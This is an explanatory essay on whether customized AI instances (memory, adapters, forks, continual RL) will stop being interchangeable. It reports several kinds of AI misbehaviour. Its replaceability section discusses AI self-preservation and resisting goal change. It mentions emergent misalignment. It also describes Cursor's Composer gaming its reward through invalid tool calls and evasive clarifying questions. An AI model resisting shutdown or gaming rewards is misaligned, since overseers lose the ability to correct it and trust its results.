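# Will the market produce many customized AI instances that are never brought back to a common version?

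## What does it mean for AI copies to be interchangeable, and how can customization end that?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train a set of weights at great expense and then use it to serve a very large number of customers. A set of weights used this way is a shared base model. When a developer has a better model, it retires the old one and moves every customer to the new one.

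Two copies of an AI model are as alike as two copies of a file, so if one stops, another can carry on. Human workers differ more, since even two accountants with the same training have had different careers. Customization makes copies less interchangeable. Users may want an assistant that remembers them, firms may want a model that knows their business, and people who run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) may want those agents to get better at the job. Each time a developer meets one of these demands, the copies become a little less alike. The size of these differences, and whether anyone ever removes them, matters to the companies involved and to an argument about AI safety that relies on copies being able to stand in for one another.

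### One set of weights, many instances

To run a model, an operator loads its weights onto one or more GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. LLaMA-70B, an openly available model, needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its 70 billion weights, according to *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models* (2025). A single request uses only a small fraction of a modern GPU's processing units, so operators group many users' requests into a batch, which the chip processes together with one reading of the weights. The same loaded copy of the weights can therefore process a lawyer's question about a contract and a teenager's homework at the same time.

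A popular model needs many servers, and the operator loads the same weights onto all of them. *SageServe* (2025), a paper on running language models in cloud data centres, defines a model type as an architecture plus a set of weights. It treats every access point for one type as identical in behaviour, so any of them can take the next request. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper on which part of such a system might count as a mind, repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a conversation in which a server in New York handles one step, one in Texas the next and one in California the third.

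One conversation differs from another in its context, the text a model uses to produce an answer. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the company's interface as stateless, which means the customer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. (A feature in beta lets Anthropic hold the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.) The customer can also insert earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from those.

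The model builds up an internal state as it reads. At each layer, it stores a pair of vectors for every token (a word or part of one) and uses them to process later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from these stored vectors to the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). Because the weights and the text determine the vectors, a second server with the same weights can recompute them from the transcript, up to rounding errors, which is why a conversation can move between servers around the country without the user noticing.

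An instance is one running deployment of a model, together with its own context, memory and any weight changes. Engineers often also call a server that holds the weights an instance, but one such server can host many instances in the sense used here, and an instance can move between servers.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is the internal state, which can include past exchanges, stored notes and weights. In a frozen system $z$ never changes, so every user who sends the same input gets the same distribution of answers, though the wording may still vary because generation involves chance. Two instances with states $z_A$ and $z_B$ are then perfectly interchangeable if $p(\cdot \mid z_A, x) = p(\cdot \mid z_B,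 x)$ for every $x$, and roughly interchangeable if the two distributions are close on the inputs that matter.

Which inputs matter depends on why we are comparing the copies. A customer cares about useful work, but predicting what an AI would do to stay in operation requires knowing its goals. An instance that has lost its notes on a client will serve that client less well than the instance it replaced, though it may pursue the same goals. Two instances might also do a job equally well even though one has picked up a different goal.

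An instance that differs from the common version can still be duplicated. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on who answers for the acts of AI agents, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that whoever copies an agent has to choose whether to copy the weights, the weights plus the instructions, or the entire conversation so far. A full backup of a heavily customized instance duplicates it, while a new instance started from the shared base model would lack its customization.

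### Four forms of customization

Re-synchronization means bringing an instance back to a common version. An operator can do this by pooling, which adds what the instance learned to what all instances share, or by replacement, which overwrites the instance's state with the common state and loses whatever the instance had learned.

When everyone uses the same set of weights, replacing a model is simple. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 and rolled the update back after it produced overly flattering answers. OpenAI did not have to repair millions of separate assistants. When copies are customized, the work of replacing them depends on how deep the customization goes.

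Written instructions are the shallowest kind of customization because they leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer or customer places a system prompt ahead of the conversation to set the role, tone and limits of the answers. This can still change behavior a lot. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI systems, observes that the same weights could support a polite, helpful character and a mischievous, sneaky one. But the change is all in plain text, so it can be replaced by editing the text. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that the company did this centrally on 22 January 2026, when it changed the system prompt behind the default personality of its model GPT-5.2 Instant. Pooling is nearly as easy, since somebody can copy an instruction that works well into everyone's prompt.

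Memory consists of notes or records from earlier sessions that software stores and later puts back into the context. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT writes a summary of what it has gathered about a user, which the user can read and correct. The same weights process every user's summary. Unlike instructions, memory accumulates without anyone deliberately writing it. Instances of one release meet different users, tasks and tool outputs, and Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that their behaviour will diverge. An operator can replace this state by wiping the notes or resetting them to a standard set, or pool it by moving notes into a store that all instances read. A note that some piece of software fails on large files could save every instance an hour, but a note that a particular user is vegetarian is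 useful only for serving that user.

An adapter customizes a model through a small set of extra weights, which somebody trains for one user or task and adds to an unchanged shared base model. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. Replacing a customized copy with the common version is simple, because the operator only has to detach the adapter. Pooling what different adapters have learned is much harder, because nobody can find the useful lesson by reading 262,000 numbers. The developer would have to train the base model on the data behind the adapters, or combine the adapters arithmetically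 and test how much of each one's learning was kept.

The deepest form of customization is a fork, a full copy of a model's weights that somebody trains further separately. Training can change any of the weights, so there is no small part to detach. *SageServe* treats a set of custom weights as a separate model type with its own servers, so the fork no longer shares batches with the common model, which is a large part of why it is expensive. Replacing a fork means retiring it and sending its customer back to the shared model. Pooling means training the shared model on the fork's data or merging two complete sets of weights.

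Unlike text, adapters and forks are also tied to a particular base model. The numbers in $BA$ are a correction to one particular $W$ and mean little when added to another. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes how, when a developer retires a base model, customers usually lose whatever they had fine-tuned on it and have to train again on a new base. That retraining, usually on saved data, is rebasing. It replaces the base model but lets customers keep their systems as different from one another as they like.

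Changing a model's weights can also have effects the trainer didn't intend. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a more worrying case, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads a model to adopt a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated settings. These examples show that someone who customizes weights for a skill can't assume the model's other behavior is unchanged. But they come from training runs that people carried out deliberately, and they don't show that ordinary customer fine-tuning changes a model's aims.

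How long a difference between copies lasts is a separate question from how deep it goes. A firm can fine-tune a copy once and never update it again. That copy may start out very different from the others, but it learns nothing from its work. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such one-off fine-tuning from continual learning, meaning a deployed system's lasting improvement from its own experience, whether it stores that experience in text or in weights. Even a simple file of notes, by contrast, may change every day. Instances diverge persistently only if the differences between them grow with use and no later update removes those differences.

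### Replacing the model and keeping the memory

Re-synchronization can also be partial. GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI retired it from the app on 13 February 2026, though programmers could still use it through the company's programming interface. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations and projects now run by default on newer models from the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 series. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with customers' own instructions, move automatically to the closest equivalent model. Affected Enterprise workspaces cannot create new custom GPTs from 26 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that earlier conversations and the interests, preferences and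 goals a user has shared can carry over, but warns that tone and style may change.

So OpenAI replaced the model's weights but kept each user's notes. Two people who had shared GPT-4o now shared its successor, and their assistants still had different information about them. The new model processed the old notes and computed a new internal state from them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests against GPT-4o's removal, found that some users experienced it as the loss of a unique individual with a character of its own. Yet what they missed was largely something they had shared with every other user of the model.

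Philosophers disagree about whether an assistant remains the same one when a new model replaces the old. Chalmers identifies the AI that a user talks to with the thread, a sequence in which each model takes over the conversation from the last, so on his view it does. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count one model running in one conversation, which would make the successor a new assistant. Arbel and colleagues treat the question as a version of the old puzzle about the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one. We can judge whether the successor is interchangeable with the original without settling this question, by asking whether it does the work as well and pursues the same goals.

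### The replaceability argument

Interchangeability bears on AI safety through the copies' goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave a reason to expect that an advanced AI would try to keep itself running even if nobody had built it to value its own existence. If an AI has a goal that extends some way into the future, still being around later will often let it do things that make success more likely. It therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, meaning that survival is useful as a means to its goal, and this holds for a very wide range of goals.

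Duplicates weaken the reason. Set out in steps, the replaceability argument runs:

1. An agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. If the agent survives, it can act later in ways that make the goal more likely to come about.
3. This gives it an instrumental reason to survive, which is as strong as the difference its survival makes to the goal.
4. A duplicate with the same goal and the same abilities is ready to act in its place.
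5. The goal is equally well served whichever copy achieves it.
6. So the agent's own survival makes little difference to the goal, and it has little instrumental reason to protect itself.

The strength of an agent's reason to protect itself can be written as $P(G \mid \text{survives}) - P(G \mid \text{stops})$, where $G$ is the achievement of its goal. In an invented example, an agent working alone has an 80 per cent chance of success if it survives and 10 per cent if it stops, a difference of 70 points. If a duplicate is ready to take over, the chance of success when the agent stops rises to 79 per cent, and the difference falls to the one point lost to the interruption.

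Two steps in this argument are easy to miss. First, a duplicate has to be available to take over. If a thousand copies are all busy with their own work, losing one may still mean less work gets done toward the goal, unless somebody starts another. Second, the goal must not be indexical, which is the word Arbel and colleagues use for goals that count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when his friend reaches the top. They suggest that an AI trained to be helpful might likewise want to be the one who helps, in which case even a perfect copy couldn't achieve its goal for it. They also apply the reasoning to existing models. If all instances of Claude Opus 4.5 share their goals, the end of one conversation isn't a shutdown worth avoiding, because many others continue. It might be worth avoiding if each conversation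 creates an agent with its own goals, drawn from its user's request.

Bostrom wrote that for software agents that can easily change bodies or make exact copies of themselves, preserving oneself as a particular implementation "need not be an important instrumental value". He imagined agents swapping memories and downloading skills until the population is more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons.

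Bostrom's remark comes from a section on goal-content integrity, an agent's instrumental reason to keep its final goals from changing. He holds that this reason is in a sense even more fundamental than survival, though he allows exceptions. An agent might, for instance, rewrite its own goals so that others can trust its promises. But in general, an agent with the priorities he describes could accept the loss of any one copy and still resist an attempt to give all of them different goals. Its indifference to losing a copy would not help anyone who wanted the goal itself abandoned, because the remaining copies would keep pursuing it. Re-synchronization can itself change an instance's goals, if the common version pursues something other than what the instance has come to pursue.

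The argument depends on there being a duplicate, and whether there will be one depends partly on what companies decide to sell. At present, a customer's instance is mostly shared weights with some added text. If customers come to rely on instances with knowledge no other copy has, or with different goals, the fourth step may fail. Whether the conclusion also fails depends on whether the copies differ in knowledge or in goals. The remaining question is whether buyers and sellers have reasons to make copies that are no longer duplicates.

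## What do individual users gain from an assistant that adapts to them?

An assistant that remembers a user's job, equipment and diet saves them from explaining these in every conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this, as far as outsiders can tell by storing text, without changing the shared weights. Researchers have also built assistants with a small set of weights for each person. If those were much better than assistants that rely on stored text, consumers might one day pay for millions of copies with different weights.

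### What ChatGPT and Claude store

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature developed, the first version kept a list of saved facts and relied on strong cues for what to add, such as a user's request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The list went stale because the trip stayed on it after July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes notes from past chats without being asked. The version released in June 2026 relies on this process and also revises old notes, so "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip.

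In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it uses a few facts about the user's equipment to name a trigger that fits their Sony camera, its housing and one of the two kinds of flash they own.

*Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of these facts. Users can read and correct the summary, but it leaves some things out. To delete a fact completely, the user has to remove the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other copies. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

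Claude's memory works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes notes that Claude saves by topic during a conversation, with a separate memory for each project. Claude can also search old chats using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages and adds them to the context. Users can edit or delete any topic, erase the whole memory, or export it with their data.

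Users can take what an assistant has stored about them to a competitor. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that users can give another company's assistant to get a list of everything it has stored about them. They then paste the list into Claude. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. OpenAI's help page mentions no export tool for memories, but a ChatGPT user can still try Anthropic's prompt. Users can therefore move this kind of customization fairly easily.

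Neither company describes training weights for individual users. People who have probed ChatGPT's memory report that it either reproduces a fact from an earlier chat or fails to, with no partial recall. This is consistent with retrieval, which either finds a passage or misses it, whereas fine-tuning on all of a user's chats would probably leave vaguer traces of many of them. The evidence is indirect, but it fits the companies' descriptions. Separate weights for each user would also make it harder to spread requests across servers.

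Because central software manages the notes, a company can change how memory works for everyone at once. When Anthropic moved users to a new memory system in 2026, it gave them until 9 September to export their old memories in case anything had gone missing. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user complained that a similar change to ChatGPT had been "really disruptive". The user had configured ChatGPT through the old list of saved memories, and said the list was a big part of why they had stayed with ChatGPT over Claude. This is one person's account, but it shows that even a list of text notes can help keep a customer.

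OpenAI's own tests suggest that the notes have become more useful. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores for 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and accuracy over time from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. The new system still failed about a quarter of the time-dependent tests. These scores measure whether ChatGPT used a stored fact correctly, not how much the user gained.

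We can't learn much about the gain from prices either. Anthropic turns memory on by default even for free users, and OpenAI began extending its new memory system to free users after cutting the computing power needed to serve them by a factor of about five. Paying customers get extras, such as more memory capacity in ChatGPT or search of past chats in Claude, but these come as part of a subscription that includes much else.

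### What a personal adapter adds to good notes

The simplest way to give each person their own weights is to train one adapter per user. Tan and other colleagues introduced this method in 2024 under the name One PEFT Per User, or OPPU (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which means training only a small number of weights). For a user $u$ with a history $H_u$ of past writing or choices, it looks for the adapter

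$$\Delta W_u^* = \arg\min_{\Delta W} \mathcal{L}(\Psi \oplus \Delta W, H_u)$$

where $\Psi$ is the frozen base model, $\oplus$ means attaching the adapter to it, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that is low when the combined model predicts the user's history well. The adapter therefore improves by getting better at reproducing what this particular person did.

Training must be repeated for each user and again as the user changes. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids this by using a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The base model first summarizes the user's history, and the system adds the past items most relevant to the current question. A second model turns this text into a list of numbers, from which the hypernetwork computes the adapter. The researchers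 trained the hypernetwork on many users at once, rewarding adapters that predicted what each user did next. It can then produce an adapter for a new user without further training, which the researchers found was 33 times faster than OPPU.

They compared the methods on LaMP, a benchmark that gives a model a person's past behaviour and tests whether it can predict more of it. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and each task had at most about 200 test users. The averages over three classification tasks, such as choosing the tag a user would give a film, were:

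| Method | Where the personal information sits | Accuracy | Time per answer, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nowhere | 50.5% | 32 ms |
| Retrieval of two past items | Context | 50.7% | 45 ms |
| Written profile | Context | 56.5% | 67 ms |
| Full history | Context | 57.5% | 462 ms |
| One adapter per user | Weights | 56.8% | 36 ms |
| Hypernetwork | Weights computed from a text profile | 58.0% | 40 ms |

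Personal information clearly helped, but it made little difference whether it was in the context or the weights. The best adapter scored half a percentage point higher than putting the user's full history in the context, but with so few users, that is weak evidence that it works better. The adapter was more clearly better on speed, because the model no longer had to process the whole history with every question.

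The averages leave out some variation. Individually trained adapters predicted people's product ratings best, with an average error of 0.28 points, against 0.34 for the full history and 0.45 for the base model. Retrieving two past reviews raised the error to 0.55, worse than using no personal information, so a badly chosen memory can do harm. Tan and colleagues also tested the users least like the rest of the population. On two of the three classification tasks, individual adapters did worse than the unpersonalized model for these users, even though they might seem to have the most to gain from a model of their own.

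The hypernetwork's adapters would also be easy to bring back to a common version. The system computes them from text, so an operator can delete an adapter and make another from the same profile, or even make a new one for each question. Two users' models would have different weights at any given moment, but the lasting difference between them would still be the text in the users' profiles. To move to a new base model, the operator would train a new hypernetwork once and then use it to regenerate everyone's adapters.

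Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, studied how small a personal adapter can be. They trained a shared adapter $BA$ on all users' data, then inserted a small square matrix $c_u$ for each user, making the update $Bc_uA$. The matrix changes how strongly the model applies patterns learned from everybody to each user. If $B$ has 16 columns, as in the example in the first section, $c_u$ holds 256 numbers, while a full adapter for that layer holds about 262,000. The most compact version of PLUME adds a few more personal weights, partly shared between layers, and still needs less than 5 per cent of the weights of an ordinary personal adapter.

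They tested it with Mistral-7B, another small open model, on five writing tasks. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how far the model's words match, in order, what the user actually wrote. On titles for scholarly papers, the base model scored 0.317, a shared adapter 0.414, one adapter per user 0.451 and compact PLUME 0.454. On product reviews, the figures were 0.139, 0.232, 0.248 and 0.243. The shared adapter, which learned from everyone's data, achieved roughly 70 per cent of the individual adapters' improvement over the base model on titles and 85 per cent on reviews. Individual adapters did add something, but much of the apparent benefit of personalization came from learning how people in general write titles and reviews, which a developer could put into the shared weights.

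A model can also learn what someone reads without learning their opinions. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on the web pages in each of 150 people's Google search histories, using a very small base model with 0.6 billion weights. Each adapter predicted unseen pages from its own participant's history better than pages from other people's, so it had learned something individual. The researchers then gave the models 36 multiple-choice knowledge questions that the participants had answered. After the researchers corrected for the models' preference for certain generic phrases, the adapters picked the participant's answer no more often than the base model did, though they gave it somewhat more probability on average. The adapters mostly gained general knowledge.

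These results are weak evidence of what people would pay. The benchmarks reward a model for reproducing what the user wrote, but someone who asks for help with an abstract may want a better one than they would have written. Predicting a customer's ratings is more valuable to a shop that wants to recommend products than to the customer, who already knows their own opinion. None of these experiments had people choose between a personal adapter and a well-written profile, or put a price on either. They also used models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the advantage of adapters over notes could be larger or smaller with the bigger models.

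### The case for a model of one's own

Some people think these tests miss most of the benefit. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should learn individual preferences. Developers now train assistants by collecting people's judgements about which of two answers is better and combining them into a single score. If 60 per cent of the judges like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, training favours directness, and the minority gets an assistant that suits it badly. Someone in the minority on several such questions is worse off on all of them. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over unpersonalized models on the LaMP benchmark.

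The argument for personalization is strong, but it doesn't establish whether preferences should be kept in prompts or in trained weights. A user can ask in one sentence for many of Gârbacea's examples, such as short or long explanations and formal notation or analogies. In the hypernetwork experiment, the best adapter improved classification accuracy by about 15 per cent relative to the base model, and putting the full history in the context improved it by about 14 per cent. Gârbacea recommends prompts for immediate needs and trained weights for stable preferences, arguing that prompts can change a model's surface behaviour but can't easily change how it reasons.

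In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) goes much further and proposes a model trained on one person's emails, chats and writing until it can predict what that person would say and want, and then act for them. Gwern is a writer on AI who has founded a startup to pursue the idea, so he has a stake in it.

Gwern's main complaint is that users can't teach a frozen model anything permanently. Their corrections are lost when the session ends unless they write them down, and each one they write down takes up context and may have unwanted effects. He also argues that examples in the context mostly help a model find a solution it already learned in training. If that is right, a person whose taste is far from the training data can't get the desired result by adding examples. Gwern says that 100,000 tokens of his own writing still don't make a chatbot write like him. He expects a personal model to be safer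 too. A general assistant has to accept instructions from anyone, but a model that has learned to be one particular person would have no more reason than that person to email their passwords to a stranger.

To build one, he would update the weights continually as new text arrives, a technique called dynamic evaluation, and have the model ask its user questions when it is unsure. Each update requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an answer, so he estimates the total at more than three times that of normal use. He suggests designing for a price above $1,000 a month.

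A model like this would differ from other copies in its goals as well as its knowledge, because it is meant to have its user's values. But even Gwern's design would not keep the same weights forever, since it logs everything and the owner can use the log to retrain from a newer base model.

There is little evidence yet that it would work. Gwern has been planning a prototype trained on his own unusually large body of writing, but reports no results. He holds that no public benchmark can measure whether a model understands what its user wants. That would explain why the benchmark gains are modest, but it also makes his proposal hard to test. He concedes that personalization by prompt works well for most users, "as far as they know to demand it". If he is right about most users, the first buyers would be a small group of wealthy or unusually productive people.

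A personal model could also learn its user's mistakes, because training on someone's past writing rewards the model for reproducing it, errors included. In the experiment with search histories, however, Wigbels and colleagues found that the adapter lowered the probability of the wrong answers its user had chosen. But they trained on pages people had visited, which are more likely to contain the right answer than people's own notes, so we can't infer from this result what would happen with a model trained on years of someone's emails and opinions.

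An assistant can flatter users without having separate weights for each of them, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 did. OpenAI could restore a single earlier version, which would not have been possible if each user's weights had separately drifted towards agreeing with that user.

Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, fixed values and manipulation, and would limit personalization with safety rules that apply to every user. Gwern wants the user's own values, not a developer's constitution, to govern the model, even when that makes it rude or heretical. Copies built on Gârbacea's proposal would share a core of rules and vary mainly in style and emphasis, while the values of copies built on Gwern's could differ as much as people's do.

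### What GPT-4o's users wanted to keep

The clearest public demand for continuity came from people using a model whose weights were not personalized. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers, who kept it until the model's final retirement in February 2026.

Some of these users cared a great deal about keeping the assistant they knew, and OpenAI evidently thought the demand worth meeting for a while. But they all missed the same shared model, so OpenAI could satisfy them just by keeping it running. If it had done so indefinitely, ChatGPT's users would have been split between an old version and a new one, and everyone in each group would still have used the same weights.

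The protesters also wanted the model to stay as it was, whereas a model that learns continually from its user keeps changing. Carrying their notes over to newer models did not satisfy the people who missed GPT-4o's manner, which came largely from its weights. A user might become even more attached to a model trained on them for years, but could not count on thousands of others to join a campaign to keep it.

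## Why do firms pay for models trained on their own work?

Firms can gain more from training a model than individuals can. A company that answers two million support questions a week has far more data to train on than one person has in their emails, and it can count how often a human had to step in. Some firms now pay to have a model's weights trained on this data, and a few have published figures on the results.

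### What a firm buys

Most of these projects start from an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights so that others can download and change them. The simplest way to customize it is supervised fine-tuning. The firm collects requests $x_i$ together with good answers $y_i$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make those answers more probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

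A law firm could train a model on contracts its partners have already corrected. The model learns to imitate these contracts, so the firm needs a supply of good ones before training starts.

With reinforcement learning, the firm only needs a way to score answers. The model writes its own answer $y$, a reward function $r$ gives it a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

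The firm puts its own measure of success into the reward, $r$. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, based its reward on whether a customer's problem had really been solved, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. The model had to learn to tell a satisfied customer from one who was still frustrated. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* counts more than 25 startups working on this kind of training. Much of what they sell is tools used around the algorithm, such as simulated workplaces where a model can practise and software that grades its attempts.

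A firm can also buy a service that repeatedly retrains its model on feedback from customers' everyday use. The requests come from people using the current version, and the reward comes from what they do next. A firm can pay for one round of supervised or reinforcement training and stop, but repeated retraining is an ongoing expense.

### From a user's edit to a new release

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, runs a fast version of this loop on its own model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe one cycle:

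1. Programmers use Composer, and software in the editor turns their reactions into a signal.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
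5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the next cycle starts from users' reactions to that one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps because feedback is most useful when it concerns the version being trained. Feedback on an earlier version makes training harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor took these measurements itself and reports only the changes, not the starting rates. The improvements are small, but a company that can release several versions a day may be able to accumulate many of them.

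The loop also taught Composer bad habits. Cursor originally threw away examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, which is a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. If Cursor ran a separate loop for every customer, it would have to watch for such habits in each one.

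At present, though, Cursor's loop trains one model for everyone. Apart from tests like the one above, what Composer learns from one programmer's corrections reaches all the others in the next release, so it learns continually without its copies diverging. The method also needs a lot of data because the reward signal is noisy, and a firm with fifty programmers would supply far less. Jackson and colleagues are nonetheless exploring ways to tailor Composer to organizations whose code differs from the norm.

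Trajectory, a startup whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Apple, wants to sell similar loops for other kinds of work. One of its customers is Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) describes how Trajectory's system analyses cases that Decagon's assistant had to hand to a human and uses them in periodic retraining. According to MediaPost, Trajectory's models now train weekly, and the company hopes to update them hourly or even after every interaction.

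Trajectory puts only some of what it learns into the model's weights. In his talk *Continual Learning*, Karanam, one of the company's founders, sorts feedback by how widely it applies. If a tool call keeps failing, that matters to every user, so he would train the model to use the tool better. If one user never wants the agent to delegate work to a helper agent, Karanam would keep that preference in the context. He would also keep facts there, such as a company's delisting from a stock exchange. Between feedback that applies to every user and feedback from just one, he sees room for learning specific to an organization, or even to one of its customers, and says this is what excites his team.

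Karanam also prefers corrections to ratings. Programmers often accept whatever a coding agent writes and discover several changes later that it broke something. A thumbs-down shows that an answer was bad, but an edit also shows what the user wanted instead. Some feedback also leads engineers to change the software around the model. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, realized that its agent couldn't efficiently look up definitions and references in code, so the company built tools for this and retrained the model with them.

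### The money behind custom training

Investors are putting large sums into companies that offer this training. CNA reported on 11 August 2026 that River AI, founded by the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, had raised $1.1 billion. General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the investment, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined. River AI is betting that firms will move from large developers' general-purpose models to open-weight models they customize and own. It says that customers can complete a complex reinforcement-learning run in 15 to 20 minutes without a specialist team, and that its service is two to four times as cost-effective as closed alternatives.

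Trajectory's funding has grown quickly. Infobae reported a first round of $15 million in May 2026. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* reported that the next round raised $45 million and valued the 18-person company at $300 million. AI Engineer, an industry conference organizer, gives the later sum as $40 million and dates the round to August. Trajectory's customers include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Rogo, which makes AI for financial analysts. Both use the platform to train open models for specialized work, such as analysing particular kinds of contract.

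Trajectory names Applied Compute, Prime Intellect and Thinking Machines Lab as competitors. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a platform for fine-tuning models. Oumi, another startup, launched what it calls a Compounding AI Factory in August 2026. PYMNTS's *Oumi Want Every Enterprise to Build Its Own AI Brain* describes it as a system in which AI builds, tests and improves a firm's model, so the firm doesn't need a team of machine-learning engineers.

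This funding shows what investors expect firms to want, but it is weak evidence of how good the trained models are. Nvidia and AMD have a further reason to invest, because they sell chips for training and would gain from the extra training even if many of the models disappointed their owners.

Three of the listed customers, Harvey, Rogo and Decagon, are themselves AI companies that sell to other businesses, and each can train one model and use it for many clients. If they are typical buyers, the number of custom models will depend more on how many such vendors there are than on how many firms use their products.

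### How the trained models compare

Intercom and Cursor have each compared their own model with the leading general models of the time. Intercom's Fin Apex 1.0 answers customers' questions in Fin, the company's support agent. Composer 2.5 is a later version of Cursor's coding model, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Composer figures come from *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

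| Custom model | Test | Its score | Best general model | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | Support questions resolved without a human | 73.1% | 71.1% (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5) | About one-fifth as much | Intercom |
| Composer 2.5 | Coding Agent Index | 63 | 67 (Claude Opus 4.7) | $0.44 against $4.14 per task | Artificial Analysis |
| Composer 2.5 | CursorBench | 63.2% | 64.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) | Not compared | Cursor |

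The clearest advantage is cost. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that Composer performed slightly worse than the best general models but cost less than a ninth as much per task as Claude. Fin Apex resolved two percentage points more questions than its best rival, which would leave human staff with about 7 per cent fewer to answer. That is useful to a large support operation, but Intercom, which sells Fin Apex, did the measuring.

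The price difference comes partly from the test setup. Artificial Analysis ran Claude at its highest reasoning setting, where the model does a lot of extra work before answering. At lower settings, which normally cost less, Claude and GPT-5.5 both scored below Composer. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer likewise scored slightly below both rivals at their highest settings and above them at their default ones. Anthropic has since released newer models.

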